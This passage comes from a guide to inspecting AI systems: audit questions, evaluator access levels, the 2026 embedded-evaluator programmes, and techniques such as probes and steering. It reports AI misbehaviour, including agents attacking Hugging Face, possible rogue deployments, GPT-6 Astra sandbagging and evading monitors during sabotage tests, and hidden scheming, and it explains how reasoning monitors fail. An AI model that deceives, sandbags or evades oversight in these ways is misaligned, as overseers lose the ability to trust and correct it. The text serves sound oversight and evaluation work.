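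David Leslie is more permissive than Rudin in his 2019 guide for the Alan Turing Institute, *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Ethics and Safety*. He advises public bodies to use interpretable techniques where they can. Before choosing a black box, they should weigh its impacts and risks, consider what extra tools could explain its outputs, and write a plan for providing those explanations. His conditions are sensible, but Rudin distrusts such tools, so a team that relies on them also has to check their accuracy.

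### The questions in order

An inspector can work through six questions and stop when nothing important remains open.

1. What claim must the evidence support? Nobody can check "the system is safe". Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside assessors try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. A usable claim names the version, the cases it covers and the failure rate that someone is prepared to tolerate.
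2. Can tests reach that failure rate? The rule of three gives the approximate number of failure-free cases needed. The inspector also needs to know the right answer in each case.
3. Could the system, or its owner, act differently under test? A credit scorer can't recognise an audit, but its owner can submit a different version. A language model may recognise the audit itself.
4. Is someone owed a reason? If so, the inspector should find out what the law requires, since rerunning the system with changed inputs may be enough.
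5. Would a simpler model do? Someone buying a new system should ask this as soon as the claim is clear. For a system already in use, replacement becomes attractive when the earlier answers show that tests will not be enough.
6. What is the least access that answers whatever is left?

The answer to the last question depends on what exactly remains unknown:

| What remains unknown | Least access likely to answer it |
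|---|---|
| Whether the audited version is the one in use | The owner's version records and a published hash |
| Whether the model or a filter refused a request | The filter's log, or the same request with the filter off |
| How close a refusal came to being a harmful answer | Output probabilities |
| Whether a model treats a case as a test | Its reasoning text, then its activations |
| Whether more training would restore a suppressed ability | Fine-tuning through the developer's interface |
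| Whether training rewarded the behaviour | Checkpoints and training records |

Asking for the least access needed keeps costs down and makes it easier to judge whether a refusal is justified. A developer can plausibly say that handing over its model's weights is too dangerous, but that claim is harder to defend for a filter's log.

### How aviation sets the depth of inspection

Answering the six questions doesn't determine how much doubt is acceptable at the end. Aviation engineers decide this before they start, based on how bad a failure would be. Their main software standard, DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011, has five levels. They range from level A, for software whose failure could cause a catastrophe, to level E, for software whose failure would not affect safety.

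At the upper levels, engineers write tests from the software's requirements and then look inside to see which parts of the code those tests exercised. Take a program that sounds a warning if the aircraft is low and its wheels are up, or if the crew press a test button:

- At level C, for failures classed as major, the tests must run every statement. One test with a low aircraft and its wheels up is enough here.
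- At level B, for hazardous failures, each decision must also come out both ways, so the engineers add a test in which the warning stays silent.
- At level A, they must also show that each condition can change the result by itself. This takes four tests for the three conditions, out of eight possible combinations.

If no test reaches a piece of code, the engineers may have forgotten a test, or the program may contain something nobody asked for. Level D, for software whose failure would have minor effects, requires none of this code coverage.

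Aviation has good reason to look inside its systems, because Butler and Finelli calculated that testing alone can't demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. But engineers can't simply apply aviation's measure of code coverage to neural networks. Almost any input runs nearly all of a network's code, so one test could earn a near-perfect coverage score and establish very little. AI inspectors can still borrow the practice of deciding in advance how deeply to inspect, based on the consequences of failure. Otherwise the depth will depend on what the developer is willing to offer.

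### Three levels of access to frontier models

Charnock and colleagues made a similar proposal in January 2026 for outside evaluations of dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Their three access levels, AL1 to AL3, combine access to the model, information about it, and time. Each level includes everything in the one below.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
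|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, reasoning text, checkpoints, a version without safety training, filters on or off | System prompt, outline of training topics, statements about internal tests, how the safeguards work and perform | At least 20 business days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, output probabilities, control of sampling, filter responses | Test methods, tool configurations and settings in use | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in capability |
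| AL3 | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning with any training objective, full access to filters | Detailed make-up of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | A large jump, where the decision to release depends on the result |

AL1 lets evaluators find obvious weaknesses and see what the model can do when it isn't refusing. At AL2, they can also measure rare behaviour more precisely and try to train suppressed abilities back in. AL3 also lets them look for signs of deception in the activations and check the company's own test reports. The risks grow with access, since even output probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and activations and gradients make it easier to reconstruct parts of the model.

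Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three standards in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models: best practice, the state of the art, and "more innovative" processes. They consider AL1 the minimum under the code and AL2 clearly feasible for companies, but acknowledge that the code can be read in other ways. In January they wrote that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model, so their case for AL3 relies mostly on research with open models.

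The levels are useful as a minimum for companies and regulators to refer to, but an inspector with one open question shouldn't have to negotiate for a whole level. Charnock and colleagues allow for this, since a company may combine deep access to the model with little information, or the reverse. But they warn that one kind of access can't fully replace another. For example, an evaluator with only a week won't get through comprehensive records.

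### What access can cost, and how to limit it

Theft is the most serious risk for a frontier developer. If evaluators work through an interface, the weights can stay on the developer's servers, but attackers may still target the evaluators. METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models, had two security incidents in 2026. METR says attackers stole a key that gave access to public models in the first and probed its publicly accessible systems in the second. It believes they reached nothing sensitive.

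Evaluators could also misuse what they receive. A version of the model without safety training would help someone plan a cyberattack, and a list of weaknesses in the filters would help them get past the safeguards. An evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues recommend accounts that expire, access limited to what each person needs, a record of every action, and confidentiality agreements. Developers can also restrict the most sensitive material to on-site viewing. To prevent tampering, they can give evaluators a copy of the model to fine-tune, then compare hashes to confirm that the original hasn't changed.

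Training data and logs may contain personal information, so a hospital might let an inspector run approved queries on patient records without taking any away. Deeper access also takes employees' time and can delay a release.

Charnock and colleagues conclude that companies can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries. That seems right for AL2, parts of which companies have already granted, but there is less experience with AL3. The safeguards can also weaken the inspection. A confidentiality agreement may keep a finding from the public, and a record of the evaluators' actions shows the developer what they suspect.

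### How much access outsiders got in 2026

METR's work with AI companies shows how much the terms of access vary. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR used unpublished internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, all of which count as outside-the-box access. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it could query the final model and a version without guardrails, and read the raw reasoning text. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published.

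METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their reasoning text, and shared unpublished information about how it used and monitored AI. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not have made it very hard to shut down.

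The companies could not veto the joint report, but METR describes other limits on its independence. Any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and companies could redact unpublished information about themselves. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment, partly to preserve its working relationships. The report is therefore good evidence for the risks it identifies, but if it doesn't mention a problem at a particular company, that is little evidence that the problem doesn't exist there.

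AI companies promised outside evaluators more access after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught that incident, which arose earlier in development. Some risks also come from how a company monitors its models, which evaluators can't learn by inspecting the model itself. In September Anthropic committed to "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged the same.

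Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had started work on these terms. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings, and METR may publicly question a redaction. Other evaluators work under tighter limits. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

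OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed agreements with four organisations, each with a different task:

- Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert their developers' control, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It can sample checkpoints and read training and monitoring records. The two also have a preliminary agreement on a separate test of OpenAI's monitoring.
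- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.
- Goodfire will analyse the internals of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and publish some of what it learns.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for Apollo's two public reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

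Critics say this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The NPR story, carried by Boise State Public Radio as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), also reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI described the alignment assessment as "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed.

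The critics are right that this is less than an employee can see, and Mowshowitz, who welcomes the programme, agrees. How much the gap matters depends on the claim. One of Apollo's four claims is that training did not encourage subversion. The main evidence for that is training data, checkpoints and records of changes to training, which OpenAI has promised to give Apollo. Another claim is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. The limits on interviews and messages matter much more for that claim, because employees may have noticed odd behaviour that the monitoring missed.

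Goodfire's task comes closest to white-box inspection, but Mowshowitz compares it to contract work because its main audience is OpenAI. The public will learn less from it than from a report whose scope and conclusions the assessor controls.

Access is also of limited use without enough time and staff. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

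Payment is another concern. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for its assessments, though companies have given it free use of their models. Even an unpaid assessor depends on the company to invite it back.

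### The credit scorer

Suppose a regulator wants evidence that a bank's credit-scoring system is at least as accurate for women as for men. The bank can compare predictions with repayments for thousands of accepted applicants, but it can't do this for the people it refused. The regulator also needs version records to confirm that the bank tested the version it uses.

The bank owes refused applicants reasons, which it can produce without opening the scoring model. Because the inputs are tabular data with meaningful columns, the bank should also try a points table, which assigns points to input values and adds them up. If the points table performs about as well as the current model, the bank should switch to it, and then nobody will need special access to see how it reaches a score.

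If the bank has good evidence that the opaque scorer is better, the regulator should ask for a complete list of its inputs and the ability to run it on any application. The regulator should also ask for the weights if a difference between groups remains unexplained, or if the bank makes a claim about every possible applicant, such as "more debt never lowers the estimated risk."

### The sepsis alarm

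A hospital needs to know how many sepsis cases an alarm catches before doctors suspect them, and how many false alerts staff must deal with. It can work out both from its own records if they include the time of each score and each treatment. The hospital also needs a description of the patients in the training data and a list of the alarm's inputs. The list would show whether the alarm relies on tests that doctors order when they are already worried.

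The hospital should also compare the alarm with a simple early-warning score that nurses can add up from vital signs. If the simple score catches as many cases with no more false alerts, the hospital has little reason to buy an opaque product.

When a hospital's alarm misses a patient, engineers should check the saved inputs first, since a missing laboratory result could explain why it didn't go off. If the inputs were correct and the alarm is also missing similar patients, the supplier should let an inspector study the model through an interface. The hospital can change the alarm's threshold or turn it off without waiting for an explanation.

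### The language model that can make payments

The financial firm with the language-model assistant wants to be sure that the assistant won't make an unauthorised payment. Even if it passes millions of tests, they could miss something that an attacker tries, so the firm should not let the model decide whether a payment is authorised. Ordinary software can enforce the limits suggested earlier on amounts and accounts, and engineers can read and test those few rules.

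No such rule can stop the assistant from steering clients toward a bad product. The firm can review a random sample of conversations and save the prompts, documents and tool calls behind each one. It needs the model's provider to give notice of updates and share results from tests run with the filters off. The firm will rarely get access to activations or training data, and few firms could use them.

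A government or an embedded assessor has to judge broader claims about the model behind the assistant, including whether it behaves well only when it recognises a test. For a minor update to a model that someone has already examined closely, AL1 may be enough. For a much more capable model that could help with a major attack or work against its developer's controls, the assessor should also have access to activations, fine-tuning and training checkpoints, and the developer should not release the model until the assessment is finished. If the provider passes the assessor's report to the financial firm, the firm should check which version the assessor examined and which questions the assessor could not answer.

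## What to inspect, and in what order

Once an owner agrees to open a system, it usually makes sense to start with the material that is quickest to examine. An analyst can read training records and settings in days and often finds the fault there, whereas specialists may spend weeks on a network's activations and produce only a hypothesis. The early steps also make the later ones easier, because someone who already suspects a particular input knows what to look for inside the model.

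The inspector should first ask the operator to stop deleting logs and to save the model version, prompts and documents used in the case, because some of this evidence may be lost if the inspector waits.

### Who is asking, and what would answer them

Zednik sorts the possible questions with a scheme from the cognitive scientist David Marr and matches each one to the people who usually ask it. For a loan scorer, the match looks like this:

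| Question | Who usually asks it | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| What does the system do? | The employee who enters the data | The score that each combination of inputs produces |
| Why does it do that? | The loan officer, the applicant, the examiner | The pattern in the world that the score follows, such as a link between low income and default |
| How does it do it? | The developer | The internal steps and categories between the inputs and the score |
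| Where does it happen? | The developer, sometimes the examiner | The hardware involved, or the country where it stands |

"Why" questions are about the system's surroundings, so looking inside may not answer them. Zednik retells a story, probably apocryphal, about a network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. All the photographs of friendly tanks were taken on sunny days and all those of enemy tanks on cloudy days, so the network learned to distinguish the weather instead. Anyone who looked through the photographs could have noticed the difference in weather without inspecting the network.

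"How" questions matter most to people who intend to change the system. Zednik supposes that a loan scorer might combine many facts about an applicant into an internal category roughly equivalent to "foolhardy", and might include past victims of Ponzi schemes in it. An examiner could show from the scores alone that the system scores such people harshly. An engineer who wants to fix this without making the scorer worse in other ways would do better to find the category.

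This division of labour suits a loan scorer better than a frontier language model. An examiner who needs to know whether a model can tell when it is being tested is asking about its internal processing, which Zednik's scheme mostly leaves to developers. For either system, the inspector should write down the question in one sentence and name the person who will use the answer.

### Preparing for what may come out

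Opening a system can expose things that nobody asked about. The owner should expect four kinds:

- Flawed data or design. IBM's engineers trained the Watson cancer adviser on hypothetical patients. Specialists then found unsafe recommendations, including a drug that could have worsened the bleeding of a patient who was already bleeding severely.
- Ill-defined processes. Employees often depart from the written rules, and a model trained on their past decisions learns what they actually did. A bank may discover in this way that its branches have applied different standards for years.
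- Secrets. The material may contain trade secrets, personal data, or weaknesses that an attacker could use.
- Unwelcome truths. An explanation can be correct and still do harm, for instance if software bluntly tells a very sick patient that they will die within 30 days. A doctor should deliver that news.

Before the work starts, the owner and the inspector should agree on who hears about a serious finding first, who can switch the system off, and what goes to the regulator. If they wait until there is a serious finding, the people it embarrasses will probably make these decisions.

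### Step 1: data, labels, objective and design choices

This step needs outside-the-box access. The inspector asks for the training data, or at least permission to query it, along with the labelling instructions, the training objective and some of the developers' time.

Leslie's guide for public bodies describes three ways bias can enter here. The data can record existing discrimination, the designers' preconceptions can shape their choice of inputs and measures, and the sample can differ from the people an organisation will use the system on. The last is the easiest to check. The inspector counts the records by source, period and group of people, then compares the counts with the makeup of the system's future users or patients.

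Labels need more care because they often stand in for something nobody recorded. A bank wants to know who will repay, but its label may be "missed a payment in the first 12 months". That label applies to someone who once paid three days late but not to someone who stopped paying in month 13. The inspector can ask two specialists to relabel a random sample of 200 cases without seeing the original labels. If 10% of the labels in a test set are wrong, a perfect model will score 90%, and a model that scores 95% must be reproducing some of the mistakes.

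The objective determines which errors matter in training. If 2% of a hospital's patients develop sepsis and training minimises only the number of errors, an alarm that never goes off would score well because it is right for 98% of patients. The inspector should therefore ask how much more heavily the developers weighted a missed case than a false alert, and who decided that. The inspector should examine the list of inputs just as closely, including those the team considered and dropped.

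A useful finding at this stage is a specific difference in the records that could mislead a model. For example, all the patients with a disease may come from one source, as in the COVID-19 X-ray data, or staff may fill in a field only after they suspect the diagnosis. Nobody can read all of a language model's training text, so an inspector can start with the much smaller fine-tuning set and search the rest for particular topics.

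Finding a flaw in the data doesn't prove that the model learned it, so the inspector still has to change the suspicious input and see whether the output changes. Documents can also mislead, because they may describe the data the team planned to use rather than the data it used. Version records and file hashes help confirm which data went into the finished model.

### Step 2: the parts around the model

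For this step the inspector needs the configuration, the logs and a way to rerun requests, but not the weights. The inspector first draws the route of a single request, from the user's text through the filters, system prompt, document store, model and tools to the final action, then reruns a failing request, changing one part at a time. Suppose the financial assistant recommends the fraudulent product in 8 of 20 reruns, and in none of 20 after engineers remove one entry from the document store. If the true rate were still 40% after the removal, 20 reruns in a row without the recommendation would happen in only about one of every 27,000 sets of 20. A single rerun without it would be almost no evidence, since that would happen 60% of the time anyway.

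For each tool, the inspector should list what it can do and compare that with what the job requires. The inspector should report a payment tool that accepts any account number, even if nobody has misused it yet. For predictive models, the inspector should also check the data that other software sends them. If new hospital software sends temperatures to a sepsis alarm in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, the inspector can find the error in minutes by looking at the saved inputs.

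Removing one part at a time can miss a fault that has two causes, each sufficient on its own. If a poisoned document and a careless line in the system prompt both promote the product, the assistant will keep recommending it when the inspector removes only one of them. The inspector can catch this by also starting with the bare model and adding parts. Reruns also mislead if they use today's settings instead of the settings in place when the fault occurred.

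### Step 3: training records and checkpoints

A finished model may no longer show a tendency that was visible during training. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outsiders examine the later stages of a frontier model's training as well as the result. The main risk it addresses is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A scheming model would escape tests of the final version only if it both judged well when to scheme and reasoned in a way people could not follow, and earlier in training it might not yet do both.

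The proposal has three parts, each of which needs different material from the developer:

- In checkpoint evaluations, the assessor runs the same tests on a series of checkpoints. The developer can run the tests and send back the results, but assessors learn more if they can query the models and follow up on what they see. They also need the raw reasoning text.
- Data inspections cover the example answers for fine-tuning, the tasks and scoring rules for reinforcement learning, and the model's recorded attempts. Checkpoint tests show how a model behaves on the assessor's tests, whereas these records can show whether training rewarded the behaviour.
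- In process reviews, the developer documents what it noticed during training and how it reacted. A developer that sees worrying reasoning may add training examples with nicer-looking reasoning. Each repair can be sensible, but after many rounds the effect is hard to distinguish from training the model directly to write reassuring text.

For example, mentions of a grader in the reasoning text might rise from 1% of attempts to 9% between two neighbouring checkpoints, then fall back to 2% after the developer adds new examples. The assessor can then ask for only the training data used between those two checkpoints, which is one of the ways Apollo Research suggests to limit what a developer has to reveal. After the fall to 2%, the tendency may have gone, or the model may have stopped writing about it.

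Training data is valuable mainly in bulk, so developers can protect it by keeping it on their own machines and limiting how much leaves. An algorithmic secret may be short enough for an assessor to remember, in which case the developer has to rely on a confidentiality agreement. Apollo Research expects little delay to releases, because assessors can work while training continues.

The case for this step depends on scheming being much easier to detect during training than afterwards. Apollo Research calls this likely but very uncertain. It also acknowledges that nobody has yet seen a schemer emerge, so the right tests are unclear, and that scheming could stay hidden throughout training. Apollo Research would benefit if developers agreed to this step, as it would from their agreeing to white-box access. The argument about repeated repairs is stronger than the one about scheming because it applies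 to any fault that a developer has tried to train away.

Training records matter for ordinary predictive models as well. If a developer trained 50 versions of a credit scorer and kept the one with the best test score, that score partly reflects luck. The inspector should ask for the results of all 50 and test the chosen version on fresh cases.

### Step 4: the reasoning text

An inspector examining a language model's reasoning needs the original text rather than the provider's summary. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that a summary can leave out hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

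The inspector reads the complete text for the failing cases and for similar cases that went well, then compares the stated plan with the actions that followed. The best findings point to something outside the text that the inspector can check. For example, if the financial assistant cites a document in its reasoning as grounds for promoting the product, the inspector can look up that document in the document store.

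*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) sets out five conditions for relying on a model's chain of thought. The model must need the text for complex work, people must be able to read it, and it must match the computation. A monitor, usually another model that checks the text, must catch harmful behaviour. The monitor must also do better with the text than by watching the model's actions alone.

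Reasoning text can fail to match the computation in three ways, and each needs its own test:

- The model may settle on an answer first and produce the reasons afterwards. The tester adds a cue, such as a mark beside one option in a multiple-choice question. If the cue changes the answer but the reasoning never mentions it, the stated reasons are incomplete.
- Writing the text may give the model room for extra computation that the words don't describe. The tester deletes or alters parts of the reasoning and checks whether the answers get worse in the way the words would lead one to expect.
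- The exact wording may carry hidden information. The tester rewords the text without changing its meaning, and a drop in performance suggests that the original wording was doing some of the work.

Even a monitor with plenty of information can perform badly. Li and colleagues had open reasoning models analyse computer code for security flaws. A jury of three OpenAI models then received the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, and labelled each analysis correct, partly correct or incorrect. For one of the models studied, the jury matched the human labels 42% of the time, while labelling everything "correct" would have scored 53%. Across three models, it labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one case it unanimously accepted an impossible account of how a program would overflow its memory. People can do better with the same material, since two human experts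 agreed with each other much more closely than the jury agreed with either.

In a second experiment, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed after a hint from a supposed authority. A rule that used only the final answers did equally well, so the experiment gives no evidence that the reasoning text helped. These were small studies of open models, and a stronger jury might do better, but they are still a reason to test the monitor separately from the text.

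The first condition is less likely to hold for newer frontier models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning text is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in this text and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. Davies and Bearman add that, according to OpenAI's system card, Astra can do many more tasks than before without writing any reasoning.

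OpenAI cautions that most of this evidence comes from tests in which the model was told to evade the monitors, and that in its other tests Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI also found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, which suggests that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

The trend differs between companies. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic found slightly more control over reasoning text in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in an earlier Mythos model. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors but still legible, with no more control over its reasoning text than Gemini 3.1 Pro after adjusting for text length. Each company publishes only some of the relevant measurements, and their methods differ too much for reliable comparisons.

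Changes in architecture may further reduce models' need for reasoning text. According to press reports, which OpenAI has not clearly confirmed, Astra uses a "looped" design that lets it do more reasoning without writing it out. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried mainly that other companies would adopt the technique and extend it until nobody could follow their models' reasoning.

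Reasoning text is still worth reading. OpenAI has said that its monitoring of reasoning text would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face if it had been running. An incriminating passage is a good lead, but finding none is weak evidence that the model did nothing wrong, especially if the model can do the task without writing out its reasoning. Where the settings allow it, the inspector can check whether it can by rerunning the task with reasoning turned off.

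### Step 5: the model's internals

By now the inspector should have a specific question that the data, surroundings, training records and reasoning text could not answer. Working on the internals requires white-box access, or an interface through which the developer runs the analysis. The main techniques need different things and answer different questions:

| Technique | What it needs | The question it helps with |
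|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Usually gradients | Which parts of this input mattered most? |
| Probe | Activations and labelled examples | Do the activations contain this property? |
| Sparse autoencoder | A very large number of activations | What do they contain that nobody thought to look for? |
| Steering and patching | The ability to change activations during a run | Does this part of the computation affect the output? |
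| Version comparison | Activations from both versions | What did an update change? |
| Description in words | Activations and a second model trained to describe them | What might this activation contain? |

### Attribution

Take a loan scorer with three inputs. Unlike in the earlier example, a higher score is better here, and the bank approves any application that scores above zero:

score = 0.8 × income − 1.5 × postcode + 0.1 × age

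The postcode value is 1 in districts that the model treats as risky and 0 elsewhere. An applicant has income 1, postcode 1 and age 0.5, all on scales from 0 to 1. A common attribution method multiplies each input, xᵢ, by its gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ:

contribution of input i = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

In a simple weighted sum, the score's gradient with respect to each input is that input's weight. Income therefore contributes 0.8, postcode −1.5 and age 0.05. The total is −0.65, so the bank refuses the loan, and the postcode is the main reason. The inspector can confirm this by setting the postcode to 0. The score rises to 0.85, so the bank would approve the same person in another district.

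The result depends on how the developer coded the inputs. Suppose 0 had stood for risky districts and 1 for the others. The formula would become 0.8 × income + 1.5 × postcode + 0.1 × age − 1.5, and every applicant would get the same score as before. But this applicant's postcode would now be 0, so the attribution would give it a contribution of 0, even though the application failed because the applicant lives in a risky district.

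In neural networks, a gradient is also reliable only for small changes. The earlier nine-number scorer gave its first applicant a raw score of 0.8, or a 69% risk of default. The gradient for income is −1.2, so according to the gradient, raising income from 0.4 to 1.0 would lower the raw score to 0.08. That is a 52% risk, and a bank with a 50% limit would still refuse the applicant. Running the scorer again gives −0.16, or a 46% risk, and the bank would accept. The gradient's estimate was wrong because unit B output zero until income rose above 0.85.

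Inspectors usually display attributions for images as a heatmap. One method Zednik describes works backwards from the output, dividing responsibility among the units of each layer until it reaches the pixels. Another, called LIME, fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour over a limited range of inputs, at the risk of oversimplifying it. A heatmap helps only if the highlighted pixels form something a person can recognise. If they do, the inspector should change that part of the image and rerun the model, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the letters on their X-rays.

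### Probes

A probe tests whether a particular property is present in the activations. The inspector collects examples with and without the property, runs them through the model, and records the activations at one layer. A linear probe then estimates the probability of the property with this formula:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, and w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. Training finds the weights w and the constant b that best separate the two groups, and the inspector checks them on new examples.

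The nine-number scorer has only two activations. Suppose someone trains a probe on them for "overstretched" and gets weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1. The first applicant's activations were 1.5 and 0, so w·h + b is 2 and the probe gives an 88% probability of "overstretched". The applicant with a high income and no missed payments had activations of 0.4 and 1.3, so w·h + b is −1.5 and the probability is 18%.

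Probes can also help choose between two accounts of how a network works. Zednik describes an experiment by Hupkes and colleagues with networks that evaluate nested sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). A network might work out each bracket separately, in which case it should hold the value −1 after reading the 3. Or it might keep a running total, flipping signs where needed, in which case it should hold 6. The outputs of probes trained on the activations fitted the running total better.

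A probe can succeed just by picking up the text that the model is reading. Li and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a model's security analysis contained certain steps, such as identifying a flaw. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98, where guessing scores 0.5. Classifiers that saw only the written reasoning did about as well, so the probes may have detected nothing beyond the text. Even when the activations contain more than the text, the model may not use the extra information.

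### Sparse autoencoders

An inspector has to know what to look for before training a probe. A sparse autoencoder can turn up things that nobody thought of. It rewrites each activation as a sum of entries from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction, a fixed list of numbers the same length as h, and each f measures how strongly that direction is present in h. Training adjusts the dictionary so that the sum comes close to h while nearly all the f values are zero. An activation with thousands of numbers may then reduce to a few dozen active features.

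Training doesn't label the features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that a person or another model has to examine the inputs on which a feature is most active and name what they have in common. These labels can be mistaken, because a feature that is most active on texts about fraud may also respond, more weakly, to any text about banks, and someone who looked only at the strongest examples would label it too narrowly. The dictionary can also lack a feature for what the inspector needs to find.

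Zednik's conditions are a good standard for calling part of a network a detector of something. The part has to respond reliably to that thing, no other part should respond in the same way, and the part has to influence the output. He cites Bau and colleagues, who found units linked to trees in a network that generates pictures of churches. Switching those units off removed the trees without spoiling the pictures.

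### Steering and patching

To learn whether a direction influences the output, the inspector changes it while the model runs. Steering adds the direction to the activations or removes it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use this formula:

h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

Δ is the direction, the double bars mean the length of a list of numbers, and α sets the strength of the push relative to the original activation. The Anthropic researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet about someone who grabs a carrot. The model normally completed the rhyme with "rabbit". When they steered it at the end of the first line with a direction for replacing the rabbit with a mouse, it most often ended the next line with "mouse" or "house". This worked only about half the time, but it is evidence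 that the model had prepared a rhyme before it began the second line.

Many interventions on a model's internal state change its output, so a changed output proves little by itself. When Li and colleagues removed variation along a direction that their probe had associated with finding a security flaw, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases. Doing the same with random directions changed the verdict in between 5 and 11 cases. A very strong intervention can also put the model in a state that no real input would produce.

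Patching uses activations that the model did produce. The inspector runs the model on two inputs, copies an activation from one run into the same place in the other, and sees how the output changes. In the nine-number scorer, the first applicant's risk is 69% and the second's is 17%. Copying only unit A's activation from the second applicant's run into the first's lowers the first applicant's risk to 37%. Copying only unit B's lowers it to 44%. Either change brings the risk below the bank's 50% limit, so an inspector who tested only unit A might wrongly conclude that it alone explained the refusal.

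In larger models, the effect may be spread over so many places that no single patch changes much. Li and colleagues tried seven kinds of analysis, including patching, to find a compact mechanism behind their models' response to hints from an authority. None of them found one, though one may still exist.

### Comparing two versions

Comparing a model before and after an update narrows the search. This could help the doctor in Hatherley's example, whose diagnostic system changed between two consultations. The inspector runs the same inputs through both versions, starts with those whose outputs changed, and subtracts the old activations from the new ones. Averaging these differences over many inputs shows what they have in common.

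Suppose the supplier of the nine-number scorer raises unit A's weight on missed payments from 0.5 to 0.9. For the first applicant, unit A's activation rises from 1.5 to 1.9, and the risk rises from 69% to 78%. For the applicant with no missed payments, nothing changes. Comparing applicants would therefore point to missed payments as the source of the change. In a large model, fine-tuning may slightly change a huge number of weights, too many to read one by one.

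Comparing two versions of a system shows only what changed. A fault present in both won't show up, so the inspector needs to know whether the older version was sound. Differences in tone or layout can also be larger than the difference that matters.

### Describing activations in words

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that the output of tools such as sparse autoencoders is complex and has to be interpreted. Newer tools use a language model to put activations into ordinary words. Activation oracles answer questions about an activation, and natural language autoencoders write a free-form description of it.

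A natural language autoencoder consists of two models. The first receives an activation from the model under study and writes a few paragraphs describing it. The second is trained to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the first model for descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin by training both models on summaries of the text that the model under study was processing, because otherwise the first one produces nonsense.

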